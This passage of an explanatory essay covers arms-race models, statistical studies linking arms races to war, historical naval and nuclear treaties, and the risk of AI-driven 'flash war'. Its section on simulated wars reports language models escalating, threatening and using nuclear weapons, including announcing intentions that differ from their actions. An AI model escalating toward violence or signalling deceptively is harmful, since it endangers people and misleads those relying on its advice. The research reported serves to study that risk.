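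When the delay exceeds the critical value, the swings in the linear model grow forever. To find out what might limit them, Faria and Martynyuk add hostility that changes with the level of arms, but not in proportion to it.

In the milder case, the swings grow to a certain size and then repeat. The countries build up arms, tire and relax, then become afraid and arm again. This cycle is an attractor, so a period of détente would not be evidence that the rivalry was ending.

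In the other case, the breakdown is sudden. Once the delay passes its critical value, no stable cycle exists near the resting point to limit the swings. When the delay is just below that value, an unstable cycle surrounds the resting point and marks the edge of its basin. This cycle shrinks as the delay lengthens, so smaller and smaller shocks can start growing swings even before the critical delay is reached.

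The outcome depends on how hostility responds to very large arsenals. The lasting cycle is likely if people tire of hostility, so that each additional weapon adds less of it, and the breakdown is likely if each additional weapon adds more. Faria and Martynyuk interpret the breakdown as escalation towards a direct collision, but their mathematics does not go that far. They analyse behaviour close to the resting point, which can show that the swings leave the neighbourhood but not where they end up. They also equate the resting point with peace, although in the equations it is only a steady level of arms. Smith, citing an assessment by Gates and colleagues, notes that Richardson's model includes no decision to use force.

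In this model, slow responses are destabilising and a faster response never does harm. However, the model has no accidents or false alarms. Information arrives late but is always correct, so nobody can launch an attack because of a faulty radar reading. The result therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that machine speed makes a military crisis more dangerous.

### Adding a ceiling

Real countries cannot arm without limit, because money, factories and recruits run out. They may also ignore a rival's arsenal while it is small and react sharply only once it looks threatening. The following pair of equations includes both features, with illustrative numbers that do not come from data.

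dx/dt = −x + 2.5y² / (1 + y²)

dy/dt = −y + 2.5x² / (1 + x²)

The term −x stands for weapons wearing out and for the burden of keeping them. The other term, X's reaction to Y, is about 0.1 when y is 0.2 and 1.25 when y is 1, and it never exceeds 2.5 however heavily Y arms. The equations have no grievance term, so the countries arm only in response to each other.

If both countries have the same level of arms, x, at a resting point, then x = 2.5x²/(1 + x²). One solution is x = 0. Dividing by x gives 1 + x² = 2.5x, which has the other two solutions, x = 0.5 and x = 2. The two levels cannot differ at a resting point, because each country's reaction always rises with the other's arms.

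The steepness of the reaction shows which points are stable. It is 5y/(1 + y²)², which is 0 at y = 0, 1.6 at y = 0.5 and 0.4 at y = 2. If both countries are at 2 and one adds a little, the other's resting level rises by only 0.4 times as much, and the disturbance fades. At 0.5 it rises by 1.6 times as much, and the disturbance grows. So levels 0 and 2 are attractors, and when both countries have equal arms, 0.5 is the boundary between them. If both countries cut from 2 to 0.6, they will rearm, but if they cut to 0.4, they will disarm completely.

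Suppose X alone scraps its arms while Y starts at 2. Y feels safer and begins to disarm, but X faces a heavily armed neighbour and rebuilds quickly. Y's arsenal falls only to about 1.3 before growing again. Both countries return to 2, so a single unilateral cut fails here even though neither has any motive except fear.

Sustained unilateral disarmament could succeed. If X kept its arms at zero for one unit of time, Y's arms would shrink to about 0.74, and from there both countries would disarm even if X resumed its normal reactions. But X would be defenceless throughout and would have to trust that Y had no other motive. Jervis observed that even a state satisfied with the present situation cannot bind its future leaders, so X would also be taking a chance on Y's future leaders.

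Lowering the coefficient 2.5, which is the strongest possible reaction, can remove the armed state. If this coefficient is c, the resting levels above zero solve x² − cx + 1 = 0, which has real solutions only when c is at least 2. As c falls from 2.5 to 2, the armed level falls and the boundary rises until they meet at 1. Below c = 2, the armed state disappears and both countries disarm. A treaty that had weakened their reactions could then lapse, like the subsidy in the stag hunt, and the countries would stay disarmed as long as nothing pushed them back above the boundary.

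Hysteresis can also work against the countries. A grievance adds a constant term, like g or h, to both equations. Once that term exceeds about 0.105, the disarmed state disappears and both countries build up their arms. If they settle the dispute after their arms have passed 0.5, they still end up at 2.

Unlike Richardson's runaway arms race, this armed state is a true attractor. Whether it is dangerous depends on the harm done by the money spent and any increase in the chance of war.

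Some theoretical work also supports the idea that a pair of countries could settle at either a high or a low level of arms. Smith describes a 1999 argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that several equilibria can exist when military technologies have increasing returns, meaning that each additional unit of effort yields more capability than the last. Arms control might then move countries from a high equilibrium to a low one. The argument does not establish that any particular rivalry has more than one equilibrium.

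### How well the equations describe real rivalries

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914. The spending grew roughly exponentially, which he took as support for the model. Jervis wasn't surprised by the good fit, because governments at the time believed that attack had the advantage and raised their budgets sharply when their rivals did.

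Seven years of growth, however, reveal little about whether an arms race is stable. In the symmetric example, two countries starting from nothing reach about 6.8 after seven years if k is 0.29, when spending eventually levels off, and about 7.3 if k is 0.31, when it grows without limit. Ordinary errors in military statistics would hide that difference. Smith raises the more basic problem that spending could also grow exponentially in two countries that ignored each other, if each had an arms industry with enough political influence, or if both were reacting to a third country.

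Later researchers estimated the equations from longer records. Smith reports that most surveys of this work, including his own with Paul Dunne, found only limited evidence of stable Richardson-type equations. India and Pakistan were one of the more promising cases. Their military spending seemed to follow an action-reaction pattern from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern appeared to break down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Estimates also change with the exchange rate used to compare budgets, the number of past years included and the other variables in the equation, so a researcher can keep trying versions until one confirms an existing belief.

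These failures undermine forecasts more than they undermine the idea of feedback. If nuclear weapons changed how much an extra tank mattered to India and Pakistan, then k and l changed too, and no equation with fixed coefficients would fit the whole period. But a claim about a particular rivalry would then need independent evidence of why the coefficients changed.

Even a good estimate can be hard to interpret. Richardson understood a as fatigue, but Smith notes that it could also measure how fast a country moves towards the arsenal it wants, or how much its bureaucracy resists change. The policy implications differ. If a is fatigue, anything that makes arms more burdensome helps to stabilise the pair. But if a is the speed of adjustment, and X wants 0.8 units for every unit that Y has, then k equals 0.8a. Doubling X's speed of adjustment doubles both a and k, so the ratio k/a stays at 0.8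 and the stability condition is no easier to meet.

Some scholars reject the action-reaction explanation of arms races altogether. Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith cites, argued that research into how particular weapons came about made it highly dubious, and that national arms policy follows internal demands. Arms makers, armed services and politicians with military bases in their districts can all want more spending whatever a rival does. In Richardson's equations this would appear as a large g and a small k. The countries would then be heavily armed, but not mainly in response to each other, and a treaty would achieve less than a change in domestic politics.

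The two explanations can also combine. Jervis pointed out that cooperation is especially hard when a military-industrial complex values arms for their own sake, and easier when pressing needs at home compete with arms for money. Domestic interests can use a foreign threat to argue for more arms, and if they succeed, the rival country has more to fear. Cases in which one side changes its arms spending for its own reasons, such as a budget crisis, help show how strongly the two sides react to each other. If the other side's spending then stays the same, the reaction between them was weak.

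Richardson conceded that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Governments do think, and they may hold back because they foresee the rival's response, or arm earlier to get ahead of weapons that the rival has not yet built. Such planning need not change the form of the equations. Smith notes that Intriligator derived equations of Richardson's type in 1975 from the best strategies for two sides preparing for a nuclear war. But planning does make past coefficients less reliable, because leaders can revise their plans in response to an agreement, a new weapon or a new opponent.

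A two-country model can also miss instability that appears only when a third country is added. If three countries each have a = 0.3 and react to each other with a strength of 0.2, any two of them alone would be stable, since 0.3² = 0.09 exceeds 0.2² = 0.04. But with all three, each reacts to two rivals with a combined strength of 0.4, which exceeds 0.3, and they all arm without limit. Smith mentions this possibility. Vision of Humanity's *Rising military spending in a fragmenting world* describes the increases in military spending in 2025 as several overlapping regional security dilemmas more than a single race. A two-country model of any one of these rivalries would leave out much of what drives it. European defence budgets rose by double digits that year, largely because of the war in Ukraine and doubts about American guarantees. Spending in Asia and Oceania rose by over 8 per cent, while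 American spending fell.

### When more arms could make war less likely

So far, a high level of arms has counted as the bad outcome. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser asks instead whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself. It can be if the state's surroundings are dangerous enough, and then the surroundings are to blame. When a build-up is not the best option, it is a mistake that makes the state less safe.

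In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, Intriligator and Brito (1984) used a model of a missile war between two nuclear powers to show that an arms race can lead to peace and a disarming race can lead to war, depending on how many weapons each side has at the start and at the end.

Suppose, for example, that a government will not attack if it expects at least 50 missiles to be fired back, and that a surprise attack destroys 70 per cent of the victim's missiles. If each side has 100 missiles, only 30 survive, and an attack might look worthwhile. If each has 200, 60 survive and both sides are deterred. Building up from 100 to 200 therefore makes war less likely, and an agreement to return to 100 would make it more likely again. But if improved accuracy raises the share destroyed to 80 per cent, only 40 of the 200 survive and deterrence fails. Intriligator and Brito likewise found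 that a race in the quality of weapons can make a crisis less stable.

Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, objected that their result rests on questionable assumptions about when a government would attack, what would deter it and what a nuclear war would be like. The conclusion in the example depends on the figure of 50. If the prospect of even ten missiles were enough to deter both governments, they would already be safe with 100 each, and another 100 would add expense and make the catastrophe larger if deterrence failed. Intriligator and Brito (1986) accepted in their reply, *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model*, that the results of a theoretical model depend entirely on its assumptions.

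By their argument, nobody can infer from rising arms alone that war is becoming more likely, or from falling arms alone that it is becoming less likely. The argument is less reassuring about the build-up itself, because a balance that depends on how many missiles would survive a surprise attack can fail when either side makes its missiles more accurate, even if neither adds weapons.

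## Whether arms races lead to war, and how they have ended

Models cannot settle whether arms races make war more likely, because their results depend on their assumptions. History offers a partial check, but people have drawn opposite lessons from it. In 1914 the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, declared that the arms race had made war "inevitable", and in 1919 the peacemakers made disarmament an aim of the League of Nations. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts that the 1930s then seemed to prove Grey wrong, because Britain, France and the United States had failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan.

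### Counting disputes and wars

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 international disputes. For each one he multiplied the two sides' recent rates of military growth, so the result was high only if both had armed quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 escalated to war, compared with three of the other 71.

Miller (2025) reproduces the main counts from the debate that followed and uses a 1983 critique by Paul Diehl to represent the objections. Wallace had not published his arms race measure, and Diehl could not replicate it. The measure multiplied the two countries' growth rates, so it could also pick up a build-up by one side alone. Growth of 50 per cent in one country and 2 per cent in the other gives the same product as growth of 10 per cent in both. Most of the support for Wallace's finding came from the two world wars, which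 he had split into pairs of opponents. If three allies fight four enemies, this method counts one war as twelve. One of his pairs was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the war was already under way.

Diehl's own count found a much weaker pattern, which chance alone would produce about three times in ten. In 1997 Susan Sample tried several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes. In one test, she applied Diehl's measure to 257 disputes, 31 of which became wars. If arms races made no difference, about 6 of those wars should have followed one, but 14 did. A gap that large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. Leaving out disputes from the world wars did not change her overall finding.

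Miller repeated the test with newer data on 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals, and counted a confrontation as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people. He is still refining his measure of build-ups and warns against using it uncritically.

| Count | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one | Share of wars that followed a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 88% |
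| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 25% |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 45% |
| Miller, 2025 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 10% |

The results in the last three rows are closer than the debate suggests. In each, a dispute was about two to three times as likely to become a war if it followed an arms race, but roughly three-quarters of the disputes that followed one did not become wars. Diehl's sample was too small to distinguish a doubling of the risk from chance. The later tests treat every dispute as independent, although the same rivals appear repeatedly, so they understate the uncertainty.

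All four counts also start from disputes, where deterrence has already failed. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race, 10 of them have a dispute, and 3 of those disputes end in war. Another 100 pairs do not race, 50 of them have a dispute, and 4 of those disputes end in war. War follows 30 per cent of disputes among the racing pairs and 8 per cent among the others, even though the racing pairs fight fewer wars.

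To avoid this problem, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, identified arms races among strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 without regard to whether a dispute followed. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely. They reached the same conclusion with a model that separates the causes of a dispute from the causes of its escalation. But arms races can explain only a minority of wars, since by their measure 13 of the 79 wars between 1816 and 1992 followed one.

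More recent evidence points the other way, although it concerns military spending in general. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, studied 161 countries over 75 years and found that higher spending did not raise the risk of conflict in the short run. A 12 per cent increase, a typical year-to-year change, was associated with a 2 per cent lower likelihood of conflict ten years later. Countries were in conflict in 26 per cent of the years in the data, so this would be a fall to about 25.5 per cent. The same increase was also associated with 1.8 per cent more battle deaths a year.

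The fall came mostly from civil wars. Benmelech and Monteiro found no significant effect on direct conflict between two countries. When they also counted cases in which one country supported the other's enemies, an 11 per cent rise in the pair's joint spending was associated with a 5.3 per cent lower risk after ten years, but this estimate rests on 61 conflicts. Their working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, weakens the claim that bigger military budgets soon lead to war. It provides less evidence about rivals that arm against each other, because spending can also rise in a country whose neighbours do not respond.

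### Three explanations of the link

*Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) urged researchers to find out whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. Races may help to cause war, as in the "steps to war" theory of the political scientist John Vasquez, which Miller favours. In this theory, the underlying quarrel is usually about territory, and the policies governments choose then make war more likely. An arms build-up deepens mistrust, strengthens hardliners at home and makes the quarrel harder to settle peacefully.

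Another possibility is that rivalry causes both arms races and war. Two countries that claim the same province may arm heavily and may also fight, even if their weapons do not cause the fighting. Limiting the weapons would then not change the risk of war. Studies disagree about how much rivalry explains. Sample (2012) found that build-ups raised the risk of escalation among both rivals and non-rivals, whereas Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011) found that the danger was greater in rivalries with a long record of disputes. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou (2023) write that the debate appears to be at a stalemate. They object that the label "strategic rivalry" is too broad to explain why some mutual build-ups become arms races.

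States may also arm because they already expect to fight. Sample (2016), in *Anticipating War?*, found that they do, at least before wars over territory, but that they make their final preparations after relations have deteriorated for some time. Earlier policies, including earlier build-ups, may therefore be partly why they expect war. Benmelech and Monteiro note that such anticipation should make military spending look more dangerous than it is, which makes the lack of a short-run effect in their data more striking.

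A mutual build-up is therefore a moderately useful warning of war. It plausibly also contributes to war, but the statistics cannot separate its effect from that of the dispute driving it.

Glaser accepts that a build-up might provoke a war and still be a state's best option in some situations, depending largely on the opponent. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) contrasts a greedy state, which the standard advice is to deter, with an insecure one, which may respond to a show of strength by arming further. A government that mistakes a greedy state for an insecure one can invite an attack, and the opposite mistake can start an unnecessary arms race.

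### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany began building a large battle fleet under laws passed in 1898 and 1900. Britain imported much of its food by sea and saw the fleet as a threat. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much faster and more heavily armed than earlier battleships that it made them almost obsolete. Britain lost much of its lead as a result, since both countries now had to start building the new type. In 1908 Germany raised its building rate to four large ships a year, and in 1909 Britain decided to build eight at once.

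Up to this point the race looked like a reinforcing feedback, but it slowed before the First World War began. Britain paid for its ships partly by raising taxes on income and inheritance, while Germany's central government had little access to direct taxes and relied heavily on borrowing. Germany also faced a growing Russian army, and from 1912 it gave priority to its own army. In early 1913 Alfred von Tirpitz, who had created the German fleet, indicated that he could accept a British lead of 16 battleships to 10.

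The two governments never agreed a treaty. Talks in Berlin in 1912 failed, largely because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war and Britain refused. German building fell back because Germany could afford less and had become more worried about another enemy. Since the rivalry continued even as building slowed, the naval race does not look like an attractor. The race had still helped to push Britain closer to France and Russia, and in 1914 a crisis in the Balkans drew all four countries into war. Grey's verdict fits the build-up of armies on the continent better than it fits the naval race, because each general staff feared being slower to mobilise.

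### The Washington Naval Treaty

A treaty did stop the next naval race. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan planned large new fleets but had little wish to pay for them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total weight of battleships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The five countries scrapped many ships and, with a few exceptions, stopped building battleships for ten years.

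Japan accepted the lower figure because, without a treaty, the United States could have outbuilt it by a much wider margin. In return, the Americans and British agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on a possible race to build superintelligent AI, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that verification has worked when a forbidden project is easy to distinguish from civilian activity and not integrated into the wider economy. Battleships met both conditions.

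Competition soon shifted to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit cruisers as well. So the restraint survived one disturbance, which is some evidence that the low level of arms was an attractor.

The treaty collapsed after Japan's aims changed. The Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931, and naval officers who resented the treaty pushed aside those who had supported it. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan then secretly built battleships nearly twice the permitted size, and the United States and Britain began building again. Neither cost nor verification explains the collapse, since the Depression had made warships harder to afford and Japan left openly. In a stag hunt, both sides prefer joint restraint to racing. Japan's new leaders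 no longer did, so reassurance could not have kept them in the treaty.

### The nuclear race and the end of New START

The American nuclear stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, and the Soviet stockpile peaked at roughly 40,000 in 1986. The American total fell as the military retired older weapons, even while the Soviet total was rising. This does not fit a race in which each side sets the size of its stockpile only in response to the other's.

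The first agreements limited the competition without reducing it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers and restricted defences against missiles. Each could check the other's compliance by satellite. But both were learning to put several warheads on one missile, so the number of warheads kept growing while the number of launchers stayed fixed.

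Large reductions came after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985. He wanted to relieve a struggling economy, and he accepted inspections on Soviet soil that his predecessors had refused. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of land-based missiles, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut long-range forces. That autumn the American and Soviet presidents announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty or inspections. Verification made it safer to disarm, but the easing of the rivalry seems to have mattered more.

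New START, in force from 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, but these stopped in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty permitted only one extension, which the two presidents had used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

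Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump at first called this a good idea, but when the treaty expired he called for a new and better one instead of an extension. Russia then said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. This informal arrangement can prevent a build-up for a while, but it gives neither side the right to inspect the other.

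That matters because both countries keep warheads in storage that they could load onto existing missiles much faster than they could build new missiles. Satellites can count silos but not the warheads on each missile. If a country has 400 missiles that can each hold three warheads, its rival has to allow for anything between 400 and 1,200. A cautious planner will prepare for the higher figure, and the other side may respond to those preparations.

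China makes a new agreement harder to reach. It had an estimated 600 warheads in 2025, and its arsenal was growing quickly. The United States wants China to join the talks, but China refuses, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. As in the three-country model, limits that would satisfy Russia and the United States alone may not be enough if the United States also has to plan for China.

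The enormous arsenals of the Cold War do not appear to have been an attractor. American and Russian military stockpiles fell by more than 80 per cent from their peaks and were still far below those peaks when New START expired. However, most of the reduction happened while relations were relatively good, so it is weak evidence of where the arsenals would settle under renewed hostility.

A smaller arsenal that could still retaliate after a surprise attack is a better candidate for an attractor state. Neither the United States nor Russia gave up that ability even in the friendliest years of the 1990s, and each tries to restore it when it seems threatened. After the United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002, for instance, Russia developed new weapons designed to get past such defences. Nobody knows how deep a cut would stop this response, because neither country has come close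 to giving up its weapons. The arrangement has so far cost a great deal of money without leading to a nuclear war, but if deterrence failed, most of the harm could come within hours.

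## Military AI and unintended escalation

AI might leave people less time to prevent a nuclear war. Some analysts fear a "flash war", named after the flash crash, in which automated forces on two sides turn a minor clash into a major one before any commander understands what is happening. Paul Scharre, who has written two books on AI and warfare, asked in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez how anyone would end a war fought at superhuman speed. The argument has five premises:

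1. AI shortens the time between detecting a threat and acting on it.
2. A side that lets machines act without waiting for a person gains an advantage.
3. The two sides' systems interact in ways nobody has tested, because each side keeps its own systems secret.
4. Escalation outruns people's attempts to correct it.
5. Neither side can safely slow down alone.

Shorter decision times, untested interactions and late corrections are features of a single crisis. Even in peacetime, both sides are under pressure because delegating decisions to AI gives an advantage and slowing down alone is dangerous. Only this lasting pressure could create an attractor.

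### Speed in a crisis and the pressure to delegate

Suppose two automated systems respond to each other every two seconds, and each response is 2 per cent stronger than the last. If a commander needs five minutes to find out what is happening, the systems exchange 150 responses in that time, and the last is about 19 times as strong as the first. If each response is instead 2 per cent weaker, the last is about a twentieth as strong as the first. Whether a clash grows or fades depends on the relative strength of successive responses rather than their speed, but faster responses leave less time to stop a clash that is growing.

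Speed also leaves less time to discover a mistake. A fast system that acts on a faulty radar reading can start an exchange of fire that a slower one would have avoided. Richardson's model with delays does not include this danger.

An exchange of attacks that keeps growing is a runaway process. It ends when weapons run out, people intervene, or one side can no longer fight. It can kill a great many people even if it is not an attractor.

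Under pressure to delegate, the time that each side's plans allow for human review could settle at a particular level. Suppose each side believes it must act in four-fifths of the time its rival takes. If both start with ten minutes for review, one cuts to eight, the other cuts to 6.4, and after ten such cuts about one minute is left, with review time still heading towards zero. If only one side went back to ten minutes, it would be slower than its rival and would start cutting again.

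Leaving this state could take years, because both sides would have to retrain crews, replace equipment and agree on limits. They would also struggle to check each other's compliance. This is harder than counting battleships, because a missile battery's software determines whether it waits for a human order, and its owner can change that software without any outward sign. If this state could cause harm within minutes, it would be a dangerous attractor.

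The strength of the pressure depends on the task. A warship may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile, and since the 1980s navies have used guns such as the American Phalanx that can detect and fire on one automatically. Speed matters much less for nuclear retaliation if a country's submarines would survive an attack, because the country can wait and still strike back. It can therefore slow down even if its rivals do not. The fifth premise is thus strong for missile defence and weak for a secure nuclear force, although a mistake by an automated defence could still start a crisis in which leaders consider using nuclear weapons.

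Governments may delegate to machines to make their threats more credible as well as to act faster. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible because it reduces human control.

### The comparison with the flash crash

Automated forces could share several features with the trading programs of 2010. They would act in fractions of a second, and they would be coupled, since each side's systems would respond to the other's actions. Their responses could also be correlated if both sides trained their systems on similar data. Both systems might then classify the same ambiguous manoeuvre as the start of an attack.

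In the stock market, an exchange could stop trading for five seconds, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. In a *Foreign Policy* article excerpted by the think tank CNAS (2018), Scharre points out that battlefields lack such fail-safes. No authority governs both sides, and nobody can cancel a missile strike. Share prices also recovered because buyers could profit from low prices. In a war, leaders may want to stop because they fear what comes next, but this balancing feedback works only as fast as they can learn what has happened and contact each other.

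The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that a flash war could erupt even faster than a flash crash, because markets are tightly regulated whereas military systems face adversaries in unstructured surroundings. An adversary may also feed these systems false information. But physical weapons act more slowly than share orders. Aircraft and missiles take minutes or hours to arrive, ammunition runs low, and many weapons need people to load them and authorise their use. Cyber operations come closer to market speed.

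In the 2010 flash crash, a large sell order and a shortage of buyers drove prices down, and an automatic pause preceded the recovery. Defense One (2015) draws the lesson that a person in the decision process can serve as a "human circuit breaker", but the crash instead supports the use of automatic pauses. Two countries could in principle agree on such pauses, for example by programming their drones to withdraw after an unexpected exchange of fire. They would have to watch for a military version of the magnet effect, since armies that know when a ceasefire will begin often try to seize ground before it does.

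### Language models in simulated wars

Nobody has observed AI systems running both sides of a real nuclear crisis, so researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind, with models that are now several generations old. Each simulation had eight nations, all controlled by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each. They scored the models' actions on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

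All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant degree over the simulation. In a scenario that began without any conflict, GPT-3.5's average score per nation rose from about 10 to 26. Every model built up its military capacity although it could have disarmed. Nuclear strikes made up at most about 0.2 per cent of actions by the four safety-trained models, but about 7 per cent of actions by a version of GPT-4 without safety training.

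In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the scenario without an initial conflict, using one small model. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words, which told the model to write down de-escalation strategies before acting, cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Still, the model escalated somewhat under every setting, and if such a short instruction can reduce escalation this much, a different one could presumably increase it.

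Payne's experiment used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On every turn, each side announced an intention and then chose an action from a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

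The games also had an accident rule, which gave a nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the side responsible knew that this was unintended. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action, and the accident rule raised it to the maximum.

The outcome depended heavily on which models played each other. In one scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat of a strategic nuclear strike and ended after 16 turns. This gives some support to the premise about untested interactions. A military that cannot obtain its rival's system might test its own system against a copy and get a misleadingly calm result.

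Deadlines also seemed to increase escalation. On Payne's scale, where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. The two sets of games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

The rules rewarded escalation. Whichever side escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. The models' briefing also described one of the two leaders as having a high tolerance for risk. No humans played, so the games cannot show whether people would have used nuclear weapons less often under the same rules.

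*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) made the incentive even stronger. Nine models each advised a country on a single move in what the instructions called an academic game. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, the opponent could not retaliate, and the instructions did not mention civilians. Five models launched in most runs regardless of language. Others were less consistent. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of English runs, but adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised this to 93 per cent.

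The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. When the researchers asked the same question five times, the five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (about 31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 per cent), which may partly reflect the countries' real policies.

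All three of the 2026 experiments tested GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's tournament, launched in at least 93 per cent of runs under each of Touchent's conditions, and recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios. A long game offers more chances to use a weapon than a single question, so the figures are not directly comparable. But such a wide range reflects the design of each experiment more than any fixed tendency of the model.

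Few studies compare AI models with people in simulated crises. According to Jensen and colleagues, Max Lamparth and co-authors compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. Rivera and colleagues did not test human players but noted that people in similar games tend to be more cautious than the models.

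These experiments are weak evidence about the systems that armed forces use. Those systems usually have a narrow task, their own instructions and data, and a person who decides whether to follow the advice. They may also run on newer models. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system as configured for use. The experiments give a good reason to check whether a model's advice stays the same when the question is repeated or reworded before relying on it, but they don't show how likely AI is to start a war.

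### What a human pause can do

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when its satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. His instructions were to report an attack to his superiors. Petrov judged the alarm to be false because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles, the system was new, and ground radar did not confirm a launch. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile exhaust.

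Petrov helped because he could check the alarm against information the satellite system did not use. An officer with only the satellite system's output, or only ten seconds to decide, could have done little more than guess. Nobody knows whether a report of an attack would have led to a Soviet launch, since senior officers and political leaders would still have had to decide.

People also make mistakes that machines do not. In July 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the airliner was an attacking aircraft descending towards them, but the ship's computer system had recorded it climbing. Better software might have alerted them to the contradiction.

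AI could reduce false alarms by checking one source against another. If a satellite system gives one false alarm a year, and a separate radar system wrongly confirms one in a hundred of these, leaders would face a confirmed false alarm about once a century. The benefit would be much smaller if the two systems tended to fail together. For example, if both relied on the same AI model, the radar system might wrongly confirm half of the satellite system's false alarms, and leaders would face a confirmed false alarm about every two years. Developers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train a warning system on, so they would have to rely on tests and simulations.

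AI might also give leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive and analysts need 10 minutes to assess the alarm, software that assesses it in 2 minutes would give leaders eight more minutes to think. But they get that extra time only if military planners don't use it to speed up the response.

Automation can even reduce the need to act quickly. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system designed to let a small crew in a protected bunker order retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems, argued that Perimeter made leaders less likely to act on an uncertain alarm, because they knew retaliation would still be possible if they waited.

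The Forge, an Australian Defence website, describes a similar disagreement about autonomous weapons. Supporters argue these weapons reduce the danger to soldiers and so do not escalate conflicts, while critics say they make unintended escalation more likely. An incident in June 2019 supports the first view. Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths of about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. However, a government that risks no pilots may also send more aircraft into disputed airspace, creating more chances for a clash.

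### How far militaries delegate

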